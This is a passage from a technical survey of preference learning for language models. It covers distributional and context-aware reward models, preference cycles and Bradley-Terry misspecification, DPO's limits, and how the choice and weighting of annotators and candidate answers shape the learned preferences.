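With k annotators, any method that removes the incentive to lie can, in the worst case, deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility. This is because, by a classic voting theorem, such a method must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating a reward function for each annotator and taking a cautious version of the median. Under extra assumptions, this nearly removes the incentive, but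 it requires a record of who gave each label.

These results concern what annotators could gain by lying, not how often they lie. A paid annotator who never uses the finished model has little reason to lie, but customers whose votes shape a product they rely on, like the students in the admissions example, have more.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can represent disagreement by giving each answer a range of scores. In distributional preference learning (DPL), the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, each answer gets a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a beats b is

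Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, a wins 92% of the time. If a's standard deviation is 3 instead, it wins only 63%. Training looks for the means and standard deviations that make the observed choices most likely. Another version of DPL replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for ten fixed score levels. In both versions, the spread represents hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it can remain however many comparisons there are.

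HH-RLHF can be used to test DPL because its hidden context, the instruction to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, is known. In the original data, a model could infer the instruction from the prompt, since most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness part. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. They then measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's scores. When DPL represented those scores as normal distributions, r² was 0.89 for a model trained on helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. When it used ten score levels instead, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² for the mixture indicates that DPL detected it without seeing the instructions, although the relabeling had made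 the conflict between them unusually hard to infer from the prompt.

The spread can also guide choices between answers. The researchers collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. The ten-level DPL model did so in 32% of pairs when the researchers compared mean scores, but in 13% when they compared the 1st percentile of each distribution. Comparing 1st percentiles penalizes answers that are good by one criterion and terrible by the other. The DPL model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66% with either method, slightly below the ordinary model's 68%.

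The same caution would not help with the Pell Grant. An answer that includes the information has a utility of either −0.1 or 1, and an answer without it has a utility of 0. Even if a model estimated these values exactly, ranking answers by their 1st-percentile utility would favor the one without the information.

Zhang and colleagues adapted DPL to datasets with several labels per pair. Their version uses ties and the strength of each preference, which the original does not use. A difference of less than 0.5 between two sampled scores counts as a tie, up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. During training, their version also allows the scores of two answers to be correlated, because an annotator who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other.

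They gave their model the same test as the ordinary reward models, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how often a model ranks a contested pair as more contested than an uncontested one. Chance is 0.5. On MultiPref, their model reached 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. The original DPL training objective reached 0.549, and it predicted annotators' choices much less accurately (53% against 66%). On HelpSteer2, the best detector was a model that predicts how annotators' ratings spread over the five-point scale, with an AUROC of 0.648. These are clear improvements on ordinary reward models, but a model with an AUROC of 0.615 still gets the order wrong almost 40% of the time.

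Opinions about an answer can cluster around two values, which a normal distribution cannot represent because it has only one peak. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Diffusion Reward Models* that 24% of the answers in HelpSteer2 received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Their model turns random noise into a score through a series of small corrections. Repeating this many times produces scores that can cluster around several values.

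The Wasserstein distance between these scores and human ratings is the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, rated from 0 to 4, the distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every answer. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of the answers whose ratings differed by at most one point. The model had learned from numerical ratings, so the result may not carry over to models that learn only from comparisons.

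A wide spread shows that something is missing from the data, but not what. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves this for anonymous votes in which annotators must pick a winner. An even split can come from people who firmly disagree, people who waver, or people who have no preference and pick at random. Repeated questions can tell the first two apart, and an option to abstain would reveal the third. The best response is to adapt to each group in the first case, average out the wavering in the second, and ask for more information in the third. In simulations, a rule that used only votes chose the right response about as often as chance, and only the combination of repeats and abstentions was reliable across all three cases.

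Without such data, someone has to read the examples. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and inspected them by hand. In 21 of them, the answers differed on whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were under-specified.

### Stating the context before judging

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put the missing information into the input. They treat the prompt x as a partial description of what the user wants. A system first chooses a context z, such as the user's purpose, and then compares the answers given both x and z. If several contexts are possible, the utility of an answer y is an average over them:

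u(x, y) = Σ_z p(z | x) · u(x, z, y).

This splits the error of a reward model into two parts. Let Δ be the true difference in utility between two answers, and Δ_z the difference in context z. With hats for the model's estimates,

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z | x) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| · |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|.

The first sum is the error in judging answers within each context. The second is the error in guessing the context, which matters more when the model's estimated preference is strong.

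In an invented example, a user wants to improve a paragraph for a journal article, and the formal version is 2 points better than the other. A model estimates the formal version's advantage as 1.8 points for a journal article and −1.9 points for a children's book. Its error is 0.2 points if it uses the right context and 3.9 points if it uses the children's book context, with 3.7 of those points due to the wrong context.

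Splitting a comparison into choosing a context and judging the answers within it doesn't reduce the error by itself. If the context is "answer B is the preferred one", judging is trivial, but choosing the context is as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues hope that a single piece of context, such as a user profile, can settle many comparisons. If so, annotators' time might be better spent describing contexts than comparing answers to vague prompts.

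One test of how well models judge within a context uses more than 10,000 pairs of examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which a change of context reverses the preference. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for nutritional facts and history, the other for the economic effects on the food industry, and each of the two answers fits a different context. Without the context, no model can be expected to choose correctly more than 50% of the time. In a small check, people agreed with the intended choice at least 95% of the time.

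The researchers then fine-tuned an existing reward model, mostly on these examples. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each model's preference matched the label.

| Test and type of context | Fine-tuned, no context | Fine-tuned, with context | Original, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal examples, short criteria | 51.1 | 98.5 | 86.7 |
| Reversal examples, longer scenarios | 51.1 | 96.2 | 74.9 |
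| Multifaceted Bench, standing instructions | 51.7 | 78.7 | 67.9 |
| Chatbot Arena, context guessed by GPT-4 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, context written by GPT-4 after seeing the vote | 77.2 | 90.9 | 85.9 |

The near-perfect scores in the first two rows come from test examples made the same way as the training examples, and the researchers had deliberately made the choice easy once the context was known. Multifaceted Bench is a harder test because another team wrote it, and the fine-tuned model still outscored the original on it by about 11 points.

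In the Chatbot Arena rows, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose by less than 1 point when GPT-4 guessed the context from the prompt and the two answers, and by almost 14 points when GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had chosen. The larger gain is an overestimate of what good guessing could achieve, since a context written with knowledge of the vote can give away the winner. But it suggests that for real prompts, judging answers within a context is now easier than choosing the context. A wrong context is also hard to notice because the comparison can still look decisive, whereas developers can at least see from a wide spread of scores that an answer is contested.

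Even the right context helps only if it changes the model's judgment. Pitis and colleagues told models that they wanted bad examples and that poor answers should get high ratings. A model that followed this instruction would agree with users' votes much less than half the time. On Chatbot Arena, the original reward model still agreed with 65% of the votes, the fine-tuned one with 52% and GPT-4 Turbo with 39%.

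Later work tries to learn contexts from the comparisons themselves. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes K hidden groups of people, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores:

p(y ≻ y' | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y')).

The weight w_k(x) is the share of group k among the people whose comparisons involve prompt x. This formula can represent opposed tastes that a single set of scores would blend. But two users who send the same prompt get the same weights, so adapting to either one requires more information. Separating the groups is also difficult when votes are anonymous. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the iced and hot coffee drinkers, but the same approach failed in their experiment with sentence lengths.

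A user's earlier choices are another possible source of context. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile of a simulated user from 32 comparisons. With that profile, the fine-tuned model predicted 76% of the user's other choices, compared with 53% without a profile and 80% with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo had also made the simulated user's choices, so real people may be harder to summarize.

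Many personalized reward models take a user's past comparisons as input instead of a written profile. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such models by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes. About 86% of the correct predictions stayed the same. Some of them should, because most people agree about some pairs. But the models were clearly using the history, since including it had raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models relied on other clues, such as the user's earlier questions. In their alternative, each past comparison makes a small change to the model's weights, and swapping the labels reverses that change. This raised accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods.

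## What a model fitted to comparisons recovers

Even when a dataset records the context of every comparison, a Bradley-Terry model may be unable to represent the preferences in it. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle: two thirds of the population prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these votes still produces scores, but they cannot represent the cycle.

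### The preferences in a dataset

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that people's choices come from scores. Let P(x, y, y') be the share of records in which y beat y' on prompt x. The preference function contained in the dataset is then

ω(y ≻ y' | x) = P(x, y, y') / (P(x, y, y') + P(x, y', y)).

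If A beat B in 40 records and lost in 20, ω is 2/3. If nobody compared the two, the formula gives 0/0, and the dataset contains no preference between them.

A Bradley-Terry model can represent ω only if every answer has a positive number h such that, for each compared pair,

P(x, y, y') / P(x, y', y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y').

The score is then log h. For any three answers A, B and C, the product of the odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A has to be 1, because the h terms cancel. In the cycle, each of the odds is 2, so the product is 8. Preferences can also fail this check without forming a cycle. In the earlier example with preferences of 73%, 73% and 60%, the product is about 4.9.

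Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of building data that a Bradley-Terry model always fits exactly. For each prompt, a developer draws the winner from one source, such as a strong model, and independently draws the loser from another, such as a weak model. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second. If the strong model gives an answer 3% of the time and the weak one 1%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. No person compared the answers, so a good fit is not evidence that the scores reflect people's preferences. Editing a losing answer to create the winner breaks the independence condition, and Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a sign that Bradley-Terry may be the wrong form for such data.

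### The closest Bradley-Terry model

When no scores match the data, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimizing the usual loss is the same as minimizing

Σ n(x, y, y') · KL(ω(y ≻ y' | x) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))),

where n is the number of times annotators compared the pair, and the KL divergence measures how far the predicted probability is from the observed one. A pair with twice as many comparisons has twice the influence on the scores.

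If annotators compare all three pairs in the cycle equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons. The fitted scores are then equal, as the Borda count result would suggest, so the model predicts 1/2 for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, and more data won't lower it to the 0.637 that a model predicting 2/3 for the favored answer in each pair would reach.

If nobody compares A with C, the remaining data fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, with A's score log 2 above B's and B's score log 2 above C's. The difference between A and C is log 4, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability 4/5, but the true probability is 1/3. The training loss doesn't reflect this error, because it covers only the pairs that annotators compared. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often, RLHF with β = 0.1 would give A about 99.9% of the time.

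A few comparisons of A with C help only a little. If annotators compare that pair one tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the model still predicts that A beats C 74% of the time.

In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues took preferences that fit Bradley-Terry exactly and added cycles that left each item's total wins unchanged. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the same values with or without the cycles, so a developer could not tell from the scores alone which dataset contained them. Over the same range, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 without cycles, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 with them.

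### How much data the fit needs

Even when Bradley-Terry is the right form, a finite dataset gives only estimates of the scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that two properties determine how many comparisons are enough. One is the margin of a pair, which is the true difference between its two scores. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the model still ranks the pair correctly.

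Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the scores of all the answers that matter at test time. Suppose annotators compare short answers with each other and long answers with each other, but never a short one with a long one. Adding 5 points to every long answer would leave the fit unchanged, so the data can't show whether people prefer short or long answers. Connectivity is then zero if the model can give each answer any score. Formally, it is

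λ = min over f, g of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g),

where f and g are two sets of scores that the model could learn and Δ is the difference between two answers' scores. The average on top is over compared pairs, and the variance below is over test answers to the same prompt. A low λ means that two sets of scores can nearly agree on the training pairs and still differ widely on the test answers.

With three answers and equal sampling of all three pairs, λ is 3. Dropping the A–C pair halves it to 1.5. The answers are still connected through B, so enough data will determine the scores, but those scores will still give the wrong prediction for A and C. Connectivity therefore affects how quickly a model approaches its best fit, but a high λ doesn't make that fit correct.

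The two properties come together in a lower bound on accuracy. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · C / (k² · λ),

where D is a constant and C depends on the flexibility of the model and the amount of data. C typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. By this bound, halving the connectivity calls for four times as much data, and halving the margins calls for sixteen times as much. These are worst-case guarantees, and real datasets may need less.

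To test the idea on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all the models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests with AI-rated answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
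| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but yields higher accuracy than the two datasets that emphasize safety, which is consistent with its much higher connectivity to general requests. However, HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly lower accuracy. The test labels came from another reward model that scores answers one at a time, so the test could not contain preference cycles.

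### Models that can represent cycles

A network that reads both answers together can represent a cycle, but comparing ten answers this way takes 45 separate evaluations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that processes each answer only once and turns it into a short list of numbers. With two numbers per answer, (a, b), the log-odds that answer 1 beats answer 2 are

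s = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

Swapping the answers flips the sign of s, as in the small models of Formenti and colleagues. If b is 1 for every answer, s becomes a₁ − a₂, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. The model can represent the cycle if A, B and C are arrows of length 0.89, with B 120 degrees counterclockwise from A and C 120 degrees counterclockwise from B. The value of s is the product of two arrows' lengths times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. From A to B this is 0.80 × 0.87 ≈ 0.69, or log 2, which gives a probability of 2/3. The angles from B to C and from C to A are also 120 degrees, so the model reproduces all three preferences. With longer lists of numbers, s is the sum of several such terms, and 2k numbers per answer are enough to represent any pattern of preferences among k answers.

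Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial cycles, which they built from UltraFeedback by switching the criterion from one comparison to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. A Bradley-Terry model could get at most about 67% right, because a ranking of three answers can match only two of the three preferences in a cycle. The input didn't state the criterion for each comparison; if it had, ordinary scores could have represented the preferences.

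On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the general model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These are the best results among the several list lengths tried. Each RewardBench item has a designated better answer, so the gains don't show that the model captured cycles in people's preferences.

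The evidence from training policies is also mixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared policies on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds of training with their own algorithm. With the smaller preference model, the policy trained with the general form won 48.3% of comparisons against a reference model, and the one trained with Bradley-Terry won 44.2%. But the general form led to answers about 20% longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was 37.7%, against 42.2% for Bradley-Terry. With the larger preference model, Bradley-Terry also led after the correction, by 40.4% to 39.0%.

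A general preference model can also fail to represent an answer that beats all the others. Suppose everyone prefers a new answer, D, to A, B and C. With two numbers per answer, D beats another answer only if that answer's arrow lies less than 180 degrees counterclockwise from D's. The arrows for A, B and C surround the center, so D cannot beat all three, whichever way its arrow points. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that using more numbers per answer allows the model to represent D in some cases, but that for any fixed number there are cycles for which it cannot.

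Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic term:

s = r₁ − r₂ + (cyclic term).

The cyclic term has a maximum size, so D can beat all three answers if its score is high enough. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of the benchmark, the hybrid reached 57.6% with the 2-billion-parameter base model, compared with 56.4% for the best general preference model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid reached 71.0% and the other two both reached 70.1%.

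These gains are about as large as the effects of minor design choices. In one version of the larger model, removing a constraint on the lists raised accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3%, above the best result for the full design. The separation is also incomplete, because it requires the numbers in the lists to average zero, and in a trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore include some of the overall ranking.

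### When the policy cannot express the scores

DPO can fail even if people's preferences fit Bradley-Terry exactly and data are unlimited. DPO computes its scores from the policy's probabilities. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, and changing the probability of one answer changes others too, so some sets of scores correspond to no policy the network can represent. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the preferences imply such scores, DPO finds the closest scores the policy can express, again weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

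They give an example with three answers, which can be called best, middle and worst, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the answers with probabilities proportional to

best: e^(−θ), middle: e^θ, worst: 1.

The reference policy has θ = 0 and gives each answer a third of the time, for an average score of 1. Raising θ makes the middle answer more likely and the best one less likely.

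Suppose nearly all comparisons are between middle and worst. People prefer middle, so DPO raises θ. With β = 10, it settles near θ = 0.1, where the implied score difference between those two answers matches the true difference of 1. But even though the training preferences are accurate, the probability of the best answer falls from 33% to 30%, and the average score drops to 0.97. The policy's implied scores also reverse the preference between middle and best, giving middle a 0.88 probability of being preferred when the true probability is 0.27.

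If most comparisons were between the best and middle answers, DPO would instead give θ near −0.05 and raise the average score to 1.02. RLHF with an accurate reward model would give about the same θ for any mix of pairs, because it averages the scores over the policy's own answers.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the score of each training answer. A penalty restricts the offsets to changes that would not affect the policy RLHF produces. In the example, best and middle must have the same offset. At θ = −0.05, the policy gives scores of 0.5 for best and −0.5 for middle, and adding an offset of 1.5 to each reproduces the true scores exactly. AuxDPO therefore reaches the same solution as RLHF.

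The theory applies to policies that stay close to the reference, and a one-parameter policy is much more rigid than a real language model. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, Gopalan and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Training on the benchmark's questions gave 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. These gains are large, but the questions have known answers, so the results are weak evidence about open-ended prompts. The experiment also didn't measure how much of DPO's shortfall came from scores the policy couldn't represent.

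### How common cycles are

Individual people seem to produce few cycles when they judge carefully. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to compare images from four generators on criteria such as typography and color. The released data contain 3,600 sets of comparisons. Each set covers all six pairs of four images, and none contains a cycle. Random choices would produce at least one cycle in 62.5% of such sets. The procedure may have contributed to this consistency, since designers continued until they had settled on a ranking.

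A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent, as in the example of A, B and C. If every way of dividing a large population among the six possible rankings of three answers is equally likely, about 6% of divisions produce a majority cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows if people draw their rankings at random, and extends the result to people who tend to favor some answers over others. But the cycle may involve only a few of the answers, and real people often agree that some answers are bad.

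Votes on whole models suggest that cycles may matter less at the top of the ranking. According to *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time in Chatbot Arena votes, even though the votes violated stricter forms of transitivity. But these win rates average over many prompts, so they could hide cycles among answers to a single prompt.

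According to research cited in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), AI judges often produce cycles, and more often when the items are close in quality. Chance would produce this pattern, because a judge that flips a coin for each pair creates a cycle in one of every four sets of three answers. *ELSPR* (2025) adds that judges may also produce cycles when each answer is best by a different criterion, and better data wouldn't remove those cycles.

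Some cycles come from the order in which a judge sees the answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a comparison of 20 language models, those that strongly favored one position were more likely to have cycles. More capable models had fewer cycles on items from Quora, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding the models that strongly favored one position weakened the correlation to −0.60 on the Quora items and to −0.25 on a second set of items, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that a model can also appear to have cyclic preferences when its repeated choices are pooled and mix several consistent rankings.

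How frequent cycles appear also depends on what counts as a violation. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, a common measure treats a 49% preference for A over C as a violation, the same as a 0% preference. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore proposes a second measure that accounts for the size of the deviation.

Ignoring cycles is easiest to justify when the answers are nearly equal, since choosing the wrong one does little harm. It is harder to justify when groups have firm and opposed preferences. In the cycle of A, B and C, whichever answer a policy gives, two thirds of people prefer a particular alternative. None of these studies measured how often majority preferences form cycles over text answers to the same open-ended prompt. Doing so would be expensive, because by Lee's formula it takes about 95 votes to tell a two-thirds majority from a tie,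 so confirming the three comparisons in one cycle would take about 285.

For now, better coverage of pairs seems more urgent than a more flexible model. If the data include comparisons of A with B and B with C but not A with C, a general preference model can fit the first two pairs exactly and still give A almost any probability of beating C. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a richer class of models can lower connectivity, because more sets of scores can agree on the training pairs and differ elsewhere.

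A more flexible model can also reproduce a biased sample more faithfully. Suppose a company sends the A–B and B–C pairs to one office and the C–A pair to another. In the first office, two thirds prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C. In the second, two thirds prefer C to A. Even if each office's preferences fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, a general preference model trained on the combined votes would match all three proportions and predict a cycle that exists in neither office.

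## Whose judgments and which answers enter the data

Developers who collect comparisons choose the judges, the prompts and the answers to compare. Each choice is a sampling step, and a poor one can bias the preference function even if every judge is careful. A company that builds a homework tutor might ask only teachers, use only algebra questions, or compare only answers that give the full solution. In the last case, collecting more votes would not reveal that students prefer hints.

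### Whom the judges should represent

The judges could represent a product's users, the citizens of a country, everyone the product affects, or experts in its subject. These groups' preferences can conflict. A chatbot that helps landlords write to tenants also affects the tenants, who may dislike the letters the landlords prefer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) treats the people a system will affect as the ideal source of feedback. Since developers usually can't ask all of them, it suggests choosing a representative group with the methods used for citizens' assemblies, or letting the affected people elect representatives or delegate their say to others.

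Statistics can show how closely a sample matches a target population, but not which population to target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose culture and values enter training through evaluators, treats this as a normative choice. A sample of paying users leaves out people who can't afford the product, and a panel that represents the whole world is hardly feasible. Once developers have picked a population, they must still decide which differences between people matter and whether to give extra weight to groups that are rare among evaluators.

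Who should annotate also depends on the annotators' role, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). If annotators extend the designers' own judgment, the best annotators are those who most reliably choose what the designers would, and a panel matched to census demographics has no special value. If their judgments serve as evidence of what a community finds offensive, they need to know that community's standards. If they have the authority to decide, their judgments count even when the designers disagree. The right role can differ from one question to the next, so a single dataset may need several kinds of annotator.

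### Correcting a skewed sample

Suppose people in group 1 prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and people in group 2 prefer A 20% of the time. If 70% of the judges come from group 1, A's expected share of the votes is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If group 1 makes up only 40% of the target population, A's share there is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the sample favors A even though the population favors B. Collecting more votes from the same mix of judges would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

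Survey researchers correct such imbalances by giving each person in a group the weight

w = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the sample).

The weights are 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57 for group 1 and 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 for group 2. With 100 judges, the 56 votes for A from group 1 count as 32 and the 6 from group 2 count as 12, which gives the correct 44%. When training a reward model, developers can multiply the loss on each comparison by the weight assigned to the judge who made it.

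Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a version that copies underrepresented annotators' labels instead of weighting them. They simulated a population split evenly between people who are more and less likely to find a tweet offensive, and trained classifiers on labels that came mostly from the less sensitive type. The more the two types' judgments differed, the further the classifiers' predicted probabilities were from the population's. Copying labels from the more sensitive type reduced this error to about the level obtained by training on a representative sample. But accuracy at classifying tweets as offensive or inoffensive hardly differed between the training sets, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the method helped only on contested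 tweets.

In that simulation, the researchers knew each annotator's type, and nothing else separated the two groups. In practice, developers can correct only for traits they have recorded. If groups 1 and 2 differ in religion but not in age, weighting by age leaves A at 62%. Annotators also sometimes give false information about themselves. If nobody from group 2 takes part, the formula divides by zero because the group has no votes to weight. If only 5 of 100 judges come from group 2, each of them gets a weight of 12. One of those five can then reverse the result, because A's weighted share is 44% if one of them chooses A and 56% if two do.

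Weighting by group also assumes that the judges from a group resemble the rest of that group. A retired person who does paid tasks online may not share the tastes of retired people who avoid computers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes using demographic quotas or weights to choose whose comparisons to train on, but acknowledges that quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

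### How people and prompts change the ranking

PRISM, the dataset with the unstable ratings discussed earlier, links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific in late 2023. The UK and US samples roughly match census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and quotas for other countries spread the remaining participants across world regions.

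Participants first described their backgrounds and values in a survey. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something people around them disagree on. Up to four language models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message in about 50 words or fewer. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", and researchers can convert these ratings into comparisons. The sample still leans white, Western and educated.

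The ranking of the models depended on who took part and what they talked about. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where any subject was allowed, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced different orders for the top ten.

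Kirk and colleagues then examined how the choice of judges affects other people. They let different groups of US participants pick the model with the highest average rating, and calculated how other participants rated that model. Groups of 10 tended to make worse picks than groups of 100, and 100 men made worse picks for the US sample as a whole than 100 people drawn from all of it. Panels of 100 white participants made slightly better picks for the whole sample than representative panels but worse picks for non-white participants, so a higher average can come at a minority's expense. When the most popular model was among the four on offer, participants rated it highest only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

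A larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that age mattered more than ethnicity or politics. In the study, 23,404 people in the UK and the US talked with two anonymous models side by side and picked a winner or a tie. The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that adjusts each language model's score for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, then averaged the adjustments, weighting groups by their census shares. The method keeps a group's adjustments small unless the data support larger ones, so a group with few judges is less likely to distort the results.

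A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. But many of the 28 models had nearly equal scores, so a small difference in taste could move a model several places. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants.

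Participants in both studies wrote their own prompts, so the topics vary with the participants. In PRISM, older participants talked more about elections and travel. A difference between age groups' rankings may therefore reflect their topics as well as their preferences.

Natural conversations also leave some preferences unmeasured. Petrova and colleagues found that 10% of verdicts were ties when they asked for an overall winner, compared with 65% when they asked about trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may rarely have tested these qualities. A developer who wants to know how people feel about refusals or medical warnings needs prompts that elicit such responses, even if users rarely send them.

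### When every answer reflects the same values

Weighting the judgments can't add an answer that nobody saw. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If a model almost never writes the religious reply, comparisons between its answers won't show that anyone wants it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that models' answers also share values, in addition to the similarity in wording and meaning that the Infinity-Chat study measured.

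One study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. Most prompts concerned two dimensions that researchers derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy).

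In every country, people's choices were spread widely over both dimensions. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of them leaned toward secular and self-expression values, where only 41% of people's scores fell. Chance explains some of the spread among people, since each person judged only about seven prompts per dimension, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the models leaned the same way.

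The candidate answers in preference datasets are usually sampled independently. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, a set of four answers has a 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15% chance of including one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that sets included an answer expressing traditional values 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Sampling words more randomly did not reliably increase these rates.

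Their solution, which they call negatively correlated sampling, is to prompt one model for four answers at once and instruct it to represent diverse values. The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it is less likely to repeat itself. This raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither.

They then tested whether the added variety helps a model learn. They built three datasets from PRISM prompts: independent answers from a single Llama model, the original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from the Llama model. An AI judge labeled each dataset while playing a person with a single fixed value, for example by always choosing the more traditional answer. They trained models on these labels with several methods, including DPO, and had the same judge compare each trained model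 with its original version.

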